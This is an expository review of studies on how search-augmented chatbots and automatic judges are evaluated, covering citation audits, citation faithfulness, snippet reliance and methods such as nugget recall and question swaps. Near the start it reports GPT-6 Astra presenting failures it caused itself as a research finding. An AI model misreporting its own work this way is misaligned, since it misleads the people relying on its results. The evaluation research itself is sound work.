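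One failure in that round shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model misunderstood the question or misjudged its evidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on the abilities of other models but limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The limit had caused the failures, so the finding didn't answer the research question. But GPT-6 Astra may have understood the question and misinterpreted its data, in which case a clearer request would not have helped.

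In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six newer and older models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A report that describes every result without identifying the important one is about as useful to the reader as a general overview.

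Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, so the scores may not apply to other kinds of work. But grading by hand avoids the bias Hong found, in which models preferred their own output to better work by people. Xie and colleagues also found that automatic judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, though changing the judge barely altered the ranking of the six models compared. If a judge has the same habits as the agent it grades, those habits may lead the agent to write a polished overview and the judge to accept it.

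## What studies of deployed systems have found

Most studies of commercial search-augmented systems are citation audits. Researchers collect answers, open the linked pages, and check whether each page supports the text and is a good source. Few measure whether the system answered the question, though some of their examples and error counts are relevant.

### The 2023 audit of four search engines

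In their 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search systems. The queries included past Google searches, questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four raters scored fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5 before they saw the citations.

| | Fluency | Helpfulness | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence |
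|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

The raters liked all four systems, although on average only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between helpfulness and the share of citations that support their sentence. The averages in the table reproduce that figure, so it compares four systems, not thousands of responses. YouChat also strongly influences the results. Among the other three systems, those with more fully supported sentences had more fluent and more helpful responses. The audit therefore shows that a reader's impression is a poor guide to citation support, but not that good citations make an answer worse.

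One of the queries was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat replied that some researchers think cooperation drives evolution, while others point to mutation and competition. The linked pages fully supported both statements but were about biological evolution. Only YouChat addressed the question about society, but its answer had no citations, so a grader who looked only at citations would rate Bing Chat far higher.

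Liu and colleagues report that Bing Chat often missed All Souls questions in this way because it tended to copy from its sources, and most of these questions can't be answered from a single web page. Raters still gave it an average of 4.15 for helpfulness on these questions, compared with 4.34 overall, so an average rating can evidently stay high even when many responses miss the question.

### Three scores for 761,495 citations

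In spring 2026, Seo and colleagues ran a much larger audit. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, covering subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered all 11,200 questions within 15 days. The researchers could open the pages behind 63% of the citations. After removing unusable citations, they had 761,495 left to grade, which make up the CITETRACE dataset.

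GPT-4o mini classified the questions, pages and citing sentences. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on samples of 200. Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

- Intent and purpose: the judge assigns the question to one of five types, such as a request for a fact or a comparison, and the page to one of six purposes, such as informing or promoting. A fixed table gives the score for each combination. A sales page cited for a factual question fails. The failure rate was 5.1%.
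- Source suitability: a second table combines the page's subject with the kind of publication it is. A forum page gets 5 if it is about programming and 1 if it is about medicine. The failure rate was 27.1%.
- Citation support: the judge compares the citing text with the page. The failure rate was 30.6%.

The rate of unsuitable sources was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance, where such sources could do more harm, compared with 21.1% for pages on other subjects.

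Citations that lacked full support usually had none. The judge found full support for 61.2% of citations and labelled 24.5% "fabricated", meaning that the page supported nothing in the citing text. But that label can be too harsh. One user asked what definition of "significant" makes it true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 answered the question directly, saying that about 99.4% did not die, so the claim holds if only death counts. It cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections. Those figures give a death rate of 0.6%, so the page supports the 99.4% even though it doesn't print it. The judge still gave the citation the lowest score for support.

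### Whether the failures are independent

If the three kinds of failure were independent, the share of citations that failed all three checks would be

0.051 × 0.271 × 0.306 ≈ 0.42%.

The observed share was also 0.42%, or 3,174 citations, and Seo and colleagues conclude that the failures are statistically independent. This match doesn't establish independence, because dependence between some pairs of failures can cancel out dependence between others. Their published shares imply that about 6.6% of citations failed on both suitability and support, compared with the 8.3% expected under independence. About 2.2% failed on both support and purpose, slightly more than the expected 1.6%.

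About 22% of the citations that did not support their sentences came from unsuitable sources, compared with about 30% of those that did, a modest difference. A reader who confirms that a page supports a sentence therefore still has to check whether the page is a suitable source.

### The trade-off between models

Models that did well on support tended to do badly on suitability.

| | Support failures | Suitability failures | Purpose failures |
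|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2 models) | 12.9% | 31.3% | 4.3% |
| Perplexity (2 models) | 28.2% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
| Google (2 models) | 31.9% | 31.4% | 4.9% |
| xAI (2 models) | 41.6% | 24.7% | 5.9% |
| OpenAI (2 models) | 43.8% | 11.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media, compared with 13% and 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the trade-off between support failures and suitability failures depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Among the other eight models, support failure rates ranged from 12% to 43%, while suitability failure rates stayed between 25% and 33%.

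Some of the difference in support may come from how Seo and colleagues matched text to citations. Anthropic and Google return the cited passage directly. For the other three companies, they took two sentences around each citation marker, which can include one that the citation wasn't meant to support. This can't explain the whole difference, since Google's models had more support failures than Perplexity's.

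Differences between companies accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation between models on each score. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' search tools. Consistent with that explanation, Perplexity's reasoning and standard models chose unsuitable sources about equally often, although the reasoning model had far fewer support failures (18% against 34%). xAI's reasoning model did no better than its standard one on any score. But models from the same company share more than a search tool, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of search.

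### How many responses contain a bad citation

Seo and colleagues found that the worst model, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, gave at least one citation that failed on at least one of the three scores in 96.1% of its responses. The figure for the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 71.3%. In some places they write that up to 90% of users meet at least one misleading citation, and in others up to 96%. Their detailed results support the higher figure, but as a share of responses, not users.

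These shares are high partly because a response contains many citations. If each of n citations fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a support failure rate of 13.1% and averaged 12.7 citations per response. If failures were independent and every response had the average number of citations, about 83% of responses would contain at least one bad citation. The actual share was 62.9%, so bad citations seem to cluster in some responses, although variation in the number of citations also lowers the share. The measure also treats a bad citation for a minor detail the same as one for the main answer.

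### What the three scores leave out

None of the scores measures whether the whole answer settles the question. Only the score for intent and purpose uses the question, and it uses only the question's type. Every score would stay the same if the question were swapped for another of the same type. The mechanism answer in the drug example, with its accurate links to a medicines regulator, would probably pass all three checks.

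The audit would also be hard to extend to responsiveness, because Seo and colleagues gave the models only the title of each Stack Exchange post, to imitate the short queries people type into search engines. One title, "IRS notice of owing money for income tax and interest", isn't a question. The taxpayer's question was in the body of the post, which no model saw. A grader would have to accept any reasonable reading of such a title or run the models again with the full post.

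### Citations that did not shape the answer

A link after a sentence suggests that the sentence came from the linked page, but whether it did depends on how the system works. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, describe several designs. Some systems write the answer from what the model learned in training, then search for pages that agree with it. Others retrieve pages, write an answer from them, and run a separate search for pages to cite. In both designs, the citations do not record how the system reached its answer. A third kind writes the text and citations together after reading the retrieved pages, so its citations may reflect what it used, but this is not guaranteed.

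Wallat and colleagues tested the third design with Command-R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase it had supported with a citation, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text as a source for its answer.

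Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, meaning that the page did not shape the statement. That figure comes from documents they had altered, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary citations. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document in 57% of cases (273 of 476) if the document was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before, 55% if the model had previously cited it for another statement, and 12% if it was about something unrelated. The 12% is the clearer evidence of matching on words alone, because a page about Nixon could not look like real support in the way that a page about *Rocky* ending with "Carl Weathers" could.

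If a system can add links by matching words, it can add them as easily to an answer that misses the question as to one that resolves it.

### Answers written from search snippets

A language model that searches the web before answering may rely on snippets, the short extracts shown with each search result, without opening a page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often this happens and how often the answers are out of date. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive.

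GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it used its own web search. In one of these cases, the model was told that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It wrongly replied that Chriss was the CEO, citing an old article on PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

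Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight model configurations the same ten search results for each fact.

| | Out-of-date answers | Citations that contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These differences do not prove that opening a page prevents errors, because weaker models opened fewer pages and some questions may have encouraged both shortcuts and mistakes. The researchers got better evidence by testing 50 outdated claims about sport with the relevant Wikipedia page placed directly in the prompt. Gemma-4-31b accepted none of the claims, compared with 14 of 50 when it had to find the page itself. Gpt-oss-20b accepted 1 of 50, down from 11 of 47. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

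To see why errors persist even with the page in the prompt, Walters and colleagues estimated which answer each model ranked highest at successive stages of its internal processing. When qwen3-8b answered incorrectly, it ranked the player's new club above the old one for some of those stages, but reversed the order near the end. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer.

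The user's request comes before everything the model retrieves, so it can end up far behind the latest page. The researchers retested models on 157 tasks that had previously been failed. Each task was to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. When the researchers repeated the full request after each page the model opened, the models got 41 of the tasks right. They might also have got some of these right on a second attempt without the repeated request.

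### Questions about the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026, using multiple-choice questions generated each day from new BBC articles in six languages. The chatbots could search the web and answered 88.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

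Chatbots that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its responses but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and came third. The comparison covered only six chatbots, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into categories. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the right topic but with different details. Suzgun and colleagues write that in such cases "the model answers the wrong question correctly".

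In some of the examples, the chatbot answered a question close to the one asked. One gave a figure for crude oil imports when asked about all imports, and another counted only the men among cricket participants when asked about both men and women. In another example, the chatbot addressed the right question but disagreed with the BBC. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, it relied on English sources, which gave 10% to 12%, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. Chatbots often substituted English sources in this way when answering Hindi questions, and they cited the English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Their accuracy in Hindi was only 79.3%.

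The category contains 490 errors, or 3.9% of the 12,600 answers, and only some of these answers missed the question. The rate could be higher in ordinary use, because a model choosing among multiple-choice options cannot give an answer in the wrong form or a general overview. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. They did not categorize the additional errors, so it is unclear how many missed the question.

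The researchers also changed a detail in some questions so that the premise was false. One article reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure. A chatbot that answers "53%" has answered the original question instead, much as people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Four chatbots that scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

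Chatbots sometimes identified the change but still chose the wrong option. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out or corrected the false detail in 78% of cases but chose the right option in only 46%. A response with the wrong choice may still be useful if the user can see the correction.

### Clinical questions

Medical librarians often write questions in a form called PICO, which names the patient, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For example, "Does drug A lower mortality compared with drug B in people over 65?" has all four parts. An answer can leave out any of them and still sound relevant.

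In *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write 45 clinical questions. Medical information scientists searched the literature and summarized the evidence for each question. In early 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok-3 answered the same questions, and pairs of information scientists compared the main points of each answer with those of the human summary.

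| Result of the comparison | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same main points | 47 | 20.9% |
| Agreed on every shared topic, but one or both had extra points | 151 | 67.1% |
| Agreed on some shared topics but not all | 26 | 11.6% |
| No agreement | 1 | 0.4% |

Blasingame and colleagues combine the middle two rows as "partial alignment", for a total of 78.7%. This total overstates the disagreement, since in 88% of the answers the chatbot and the information scientist agreed on everything they both covered. They differed mainly in what each left out. In at least 132 of the 225 comparisons, the information scientist's summary included points missing from the chatbot's answer.

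The figures do not measure whether the missing points mattered. A chatbot answer that left out a minor limitation of a trial could be counted in the same row as one that left out the comparison the question asked for. Blasingame and colleagues note that somebody still has to assess the extra points for validity and relevance. They also do not treat the human summaries as a standard of accuracy, because no clinical experts had reviewed them. The raters knew which answers came from chatbots, and one rater in each pair had written the summary being compared, which may have affected their judgements.

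The questions were also unusually clear. The chatbots had written them to a template, and a medically trained information scientist had removed implausible ones. Patients and doctors often leave out part of what they want to know, and in other experiments, leaving out details led to many more answers that missed the question.

### Users' votes and follow-up questions

Users have an advantage over outside graders because they know what they meant to ask. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations from a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous search-augmented models and could vote for the better response. Users cast 12,652 votes in seven weeks. On a sample of 100 conversations, experts agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may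 come from experts not knowing what the user wanted, and some from careless or idiosyncratic votes.

To find out which features went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues fitted the kind of Bradley-Terry model that leaderboards use to adjust for style, with a coefficient β for each feature. If two responses are otherwise equal and one leads by d on that feature, the predicted odds that it wins are

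exp(βd) to 1.

The lead d is normalised, so a lead of 1 does not mean one extra citation. For about 800 conversations, an automatic pipeline checked whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim beside it.

| Type of citation | Coefficient | Predicted chance of winning with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |

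Users preferred responses with more irrelevant citations almost as much as those with more supporting ones. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway users, but they stress that their analysis is correlational, since they did not add irrelevant links to some responses at random. Users may have preferred responses with many links because those responses were longer or covered more of what they wanted. Ding and colleagues did assign links at random, and their participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with valid ones.

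Other results suggest that users give some weight to whether a response fits their question. Longer responses generally did better (coefficient 0.334), but less so when the user wanted a single fact (0.156). Responses that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others. The researchers read some of the losing responses and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events. Users didn't give reasons for their votes, though, so the votes can't show how often a response lost because it missed the question.

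A user's next message could be a better sign of whether an answer missed the question. In 22.4% of the conversations the user wrote more than once, typically to clarify the request or ask a follow-up question. Satisfied users also ask for more, and dissatisfied ones may leave, so this share doesn't measure how often answers missed the question. Messages that repeat or correct the original question would be stronger evidence. Wen and colleagues' logs contain such revisions, but from only three people.

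## How to measure the gap between reading well and answering well

Measuring the gap requires judging each answer twice, once on whether it looks good to a reader and once on whether it answers the question. A single score can't separate the two. For example, *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) uses a scale on which an off-topic answer gets 1, a factually incorrect one gets 2, and a factual one with too little useful information gets 4. An average of 3 on that scale could come from a system that often misses the question or from one that often gets the facts slightly wrong.

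### A scoring procedure

1. Record the question and what the asker needs the answer for, before anybody sees an answer.
2. Write down what would settle it. For the drug question, an answer must say whether people over 65 die less often, equally often or more often on drug A than on drug B, or that nobody has compared them. List the likely misses too, such as a comparison with a placebo or a trial in younger patients.
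3. Show each answer to ordinary readers in its original form and ask whether it looks good.
4. Give other graders the same answers without links, headings or bold type, next to the question and the criteria. They mark each answer as a pass or a fail and copy out the passage that settles the question. If there is nothing to copy, the answer fails.
5. Score correctness, citation support and source suitability separately.
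6. Count how many answers look good and fail step 4.

Graders need the criteria before they read an answer, because a fluent answer can change their idea of what was asked, as it did for many listeners in Rogers and Norton's study.

Separate scoring matters because one overall impression tends to affect every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 automatic judges grade 2,377 student essays. Scoring each quality in a separate request, instead of all at once, halved the halo effect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that one judge's scores for instruction following correlated at 0.64 to 0.75 with its scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, even after controlling for differences between prompts and between models. Some of that correlation is probably real, since a careful answer is often good in several ways, but a score that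 tracks the others so closely is a poor measure of responsiveness alone.

Precise instructions may help judges score fluency and relevance separately. The judge prompts in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) exclude relevance and accuracy from the fluency score and allow full marks for simple prose. The relevance prompt rules out picking a winner for its fluency, length or polish. Relevance also needs a strict definition, because a fluent answer that misses the question is nearly always on topic. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) found that being on topic is essential for a relevant text but not sufficient.

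Graders can safely delete an answer's formatting to hide its style, but rewriting the answer in plain prose may change its score for other reasons. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had a model shorten passages and kept only the versions that a second check found to have the same meaning. Automatic judges still rated the shortened passages as less relevant. Graders can avoid rewriting by copying out the passage that answers the question, which also makes them look for an answer instead of forming an impression.

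If the question's wording leaves the asker's intention unclear, the asker should grade in step 4. But an asker who doesn't know the subject may accept the mechanism answer, which explains how drug A works but never compares deaths. In that case, the asker can decide what would count as an answer, and an expert can decide whether the text provides it.

### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose that readers and graders score 100 answers with this procedure. The numbers are invented.

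| | Settles the question | Misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks good | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| Does not look good | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The gap is the share of good-looking answers that miss the question:

34 / 90 = 38%.

Subtracting the totals (90 − 60 = 30) undercounts the fluent answers that miss the question, because the four clumsy answers that settle it cancel out four of them. Average scores for the two qualities therefore can't show how often an answer has one without the other, so an evaluation has to report both results for each answer.

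The table also shows that looking good is weak evidence that an answer is responsive. Of the 60 responsive answers, 56 look good (93%), as do 34 of the 40 that miss the question (85%). Looking good therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is responsive by only 0.93/0.85, or about 1.1. A good-looking answer has a 62% chance of being responsive, compared with 60% for an answer picked at random.

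The same table works for other qualities. Replacing "looks good" with "every citation supports its sentence" gives the share of well-cited answers that miss the question.

### Nugget recall

Writing criteria and reading every answer is slow, so evaluators often use measures that split the work into smaller decisions or automate it. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has graded answers by "nuggets" since 2003. A nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent. A good answer must include the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" ones are worth having but not essential.

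Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how TREC's 2024 track on search-augmented answers used them. Assessors or a language model drew up a list of nuggets from documents on the topic, then marked each as fully supported, partly supported or absent in each answer. The main score ignores partial support:

vital recall = (vital nuggets the answer fully supports) / (all vital nuggets).

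One query was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. According to one answer, they captured people inland and sold them to European traders. Pradeep and colleagues show five nuggets for this query from each of two lists, one generated automatically and one edited by an assessor. The answer fully supports two of the four vital nuggets in the automatic sample, for a recall of 50%. In the sample from the edited list, the only vital nugget is that the rulers sold slaves to European traders, so recall is 100%. The difference comes entirely from which nuggets each list marks as vital.

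Because the nuggets come from documents about the topic, a list can include facts the user never asked for. Vital nuggets also count equally, so a general overview of the two drugs can score well without comparing deaths, just as it can on a rubric. Evaluators can prevent this by first checking whether each answer contains the nugget that answers the question, then using recall to compare only those that do.

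Recall also doesn't measure what else an answer contains. Suppose an answer to the drug question states that some studies found fewer deaths on drug A, some found the same number and some found more. A lenient grader could find the right nugget in it, even though the answer leaves every possibility open.

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, added a measure closer to the request. They split each long request into parts, such as athletes' pay and the cultural influence of sport, and count a part as covered if the answer fully supports at least one nugget assigned to it. The system that scored best under human grading had 39% vital recall and 70% coverage. Coverage can show that an answer left out a whole part of the request, but one fully supported nugget is enough to cover a part. Assessors could also add parts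 for nuggets that didn't fit the existing ones, so the documents could still influence what counted as the request.

Nugget scores rank systems more reliably than they grade single answers. Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

When scores were averaged over all topics, fully automatic grading agreed with human grading of edited nuggets at τ = 0.887, meaning the two methods put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order, ignoring ties. On single topics, τ averaged 0.490, or about 75% of pairs. That average rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and only the marking was automatic. Editing a topic's nuggets took an assessor about an hour, compared with two and a half hours to write them from scratch.

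The scores are less stable than the rankings. In 2024 GPT-4o was stricter than NIST's assessors, finding full support for 27.2% of the edited nuggets where people found it for 35.6%. In 2025 GPT-4.1 was more lenient than people, giving higher vital recall to all 20 human-graded systems and raising the top system from 39% to 48%. An evaluator who wants to know how many answers miss the question, and not only which system misses fewest, needs human grades on some of the same answers.

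A report can also score much higher on a checklist than on nuggets. With the largest document collection in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, reports written with Claude Sonnet 4 met 88.5% of a checklist derived from the request but fully covered only 41.8% of the nuggets, the key insights in the web pages.

Combining recall and citation support into one score hides the gap again. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of sentence support and nugget coverage. A report with 90% support and 30% coverage scores 0.45, the same as a report with 45% on both, even though the first is well cited and leaves out most of the answer.

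### Question reconstruction

Another measure needs no list of facts. In *Ragas* (2023), Es, James and colleagues had a language model read an answer and guess the question. The method converts the original question q and each guess qᵢ into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and averages how similar they are:

answer relevance = (1/n) Σ cos(q, qᵢ).

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If an answer is about how drug A affects the heart, the guesses should be about that too, so their similarity to a question about deaths should be lower.

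An answer that merely restates the question scores well on this measure. "Whether drug A lowers mortality compared with drug B in people over 65 is an important question that doctors should consider carefully" answers nothing, but a model could recover the original question from it almost word for word. The model couldn't recover the question from a bare "No", even though that may settle it completely. False answers score as well as true ones because Es and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy out of the score.

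Answers to a neighbouring question are a more common problem. "Does drug A lower mortality compared with a placebo in people over 65?" shares its subject and nearly all its words with the original, so the embeddings are likely to be close. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows how uninformative such similarities can be. It compared four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of people's replies. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99 for every model, but a separate classifier labelled 86% to 90% of the answers as neither following from the summary nor contradicting it. Krishnappa and colleagues read the high similarities as a sign that the models preserved the meaning, but the similarities could equally mean that this embedding method gives almost any two texts on a subject a high score.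 An evaluator can check this by measuring the similarity of pairs known not to match.

Es and colleagues validated their measure on 50 questions, each with an ordinary answer and a deliberately incomplete one. The measure agreed with people's choices in 78% of pairs, compared with 52% when ChatGPT rated relevance from 0 to 10. However, this tested only incomplete answers, which are one kind of miss. *ARES* (2023) later reported that a judge trained for the task was 14.4 percentage points more accurate on answer relevance than Es and colleagues' measure.

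A more recent study, *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), provides no evidence that question reconstruction can find an answer that misses the question. It compared its version of the measure with two people's ratings of 90 answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The measure matched the raters' scores on a three-point scale for 80% to 90% of the answers, depending on the document. But the raters scored all 60 answers about the first two documents as fully relevant, so a program that always gave full marks would have matched them every time. On *Alice*, the raters marked down a few answers, and the measure marked down different ones.

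The measure can also give honest replies low scores. In Rehman and colleagues' version, "I don't know based on the provided context" scores zero. A true statement that no trial has compared the two drugs might also score zero if the judge rated it as evasive.

### The question swap

Automatic judges do much of this grading, so an evaluator should test whether they read the question. In a question swap, a judge grades the same answer twice, once under the real question q and once under a neighbouring question q′ that the answer does not settle. Let s be the share of answers it passes under q, and f the share it passes under q′. The result is the difference,

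D = s − f.

This measure has the same form as selectivity, but it keeps the answer fixed and tests the judge. A judge that scores only polish passes the same answers both times, so its D is 0. A perfect judge has a D of 1 if every answer settles q and none settles q′.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge grades 100 answers that settle their questions. It passes 92% of them when they are paired with the right question and 70% when they are paired with a neighbouring one, a difference of 22 points. The judge therefore catches only 30% of the misses, which can't be seen from the 92% alone.

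If the same judge graded the 100 answers in the earlier example, and their misses were about as hard to spot, it would pass

0.92 × 60 + 0.70 × 40 = 83 answers,

although only 60 settle the question. The evaluator could try to correct the result. If the judge passes a share J of all answers, the estimated share that settles the question is

(J − f) / (s − f) = (0.832 − 0.70) / 0.22 = 60%.

But dividing by 0.22 multiplies any error in J by about 4.5, so if the judge happened to pass 86 answers instead of 83, the estimate would rise to 73%. Finding a judge with a larger D is better than correcting the results of a poor one.

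The neighbouring question has to be close to the original because, as in the tests of reward models, a change of subject would be too easy to detect. For the drug question, an evaluator could change "drug B" to "a placebo", or "over 65" to "under 50". A person should then check that the original answer doesn't also answer the new question, since a full table of death rates could answer both.

A judge can do well on the swap by matching words. It might fail the answer under "placebo" only because the answer never uses that word. Such a judge would also accept an answer that merely repeats the question. Yu and colleagues found that four small models were highly sensitive to surface wording when judging whether passages were relevant to a query. On a simple relevant-or-not scale, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. They were about equally confident when right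 and when wrong. A useful control is therefore a third condition in which the judge grades a fluent restatement of the question, which should fail.

A judge may also fail the swapped version for an irrelevant reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer relies on a clause that is no longer in force. Gemma's catch rate was 76% when any objection counted, but only 24% of its reviews named the right clause and gave the right reason. The models also objected to many matched answers that had nothing wrong with them. Asking the judge to explain why it failed each answer helps, but someone must then grade the explanations. On a sample of 50, the study's automatic scorer agreed with a person only 70% of the time, short of the 95% target set in advance.

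The early test most similar to the question swap changes the answer instead of the question. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) paired a plain answer to the real instruction with an often more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. GPT-4 picked the right answer in 64.2% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and in 93.5% of ordinary pairs. The first figure is low partly because the researchers had kept pairs that misled judges built on ChatGPT. Telling GPT-4 to prioritise following the instruction raised its accuracy on these pairs to 78.7%. Having it also write its own answer and criteria for the particular instruction before judging raised accuracy to 85.4%, which supports writing criteria in advance.

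Later judges did well, but not perfectly, on the similar Focus test. *Judge as A Judge* (2025) found that hiding the question made judges worse at picking good answers. The effect was smaller for larger models, which may be better at inferring the question from the rest of the input.

A judge given a reference answer may still ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answer with a different one and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. They followed the reference more reliably when it matched that knowledge. In a question swap, a judge could similarly pass an answer because it matches the judge's own knowledge, even if it doesn't address the question.

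### Agreement between graders

At least two people should grade a sample of the answers independently. Raw agreement between them can be misleading when most answers get the same grade. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86% of 1,600 summaries. A judge that always gave 5 would agree with the experts 86% of the time without distinguishing between any of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts on only 13% because it was stricter. Yet its more detailed scores tended to rank the summaries in the experts' order (τ = 0.25).

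Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same pass rate but graded at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that always gives 5. When misses are rare it depends on very few answers, so the sample should include enough of them, if necessary by adding known misses.

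The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an automatic judge with people on legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of 0.74. But the judge was stricter in nearly all the disagreements, so it gave the system a score of 62.1%, while people gave it 72.0%. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. That might be the right decision in a test of responsiveness, which is another reason to decide beforehand how complete an answer must be.

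### Checking automatic judges against people

A judge's strictness can determine the size of the measured gap. Scores from Sunkavalli's 12 judges correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their averages for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A new version of a model could shift scores by as much as 133 points. Adjusting each judge to match human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment could remove. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five changes between versions. Averaging repeated grades from one judge made its scores more stable but no more accurate.

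The human sample should cover substance as well as style. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' written work for a Polish legal qualification. Its scores were close to the examiners' for style and language but very different for content. It gave 90 points to the best work and 85 to a much worse one.

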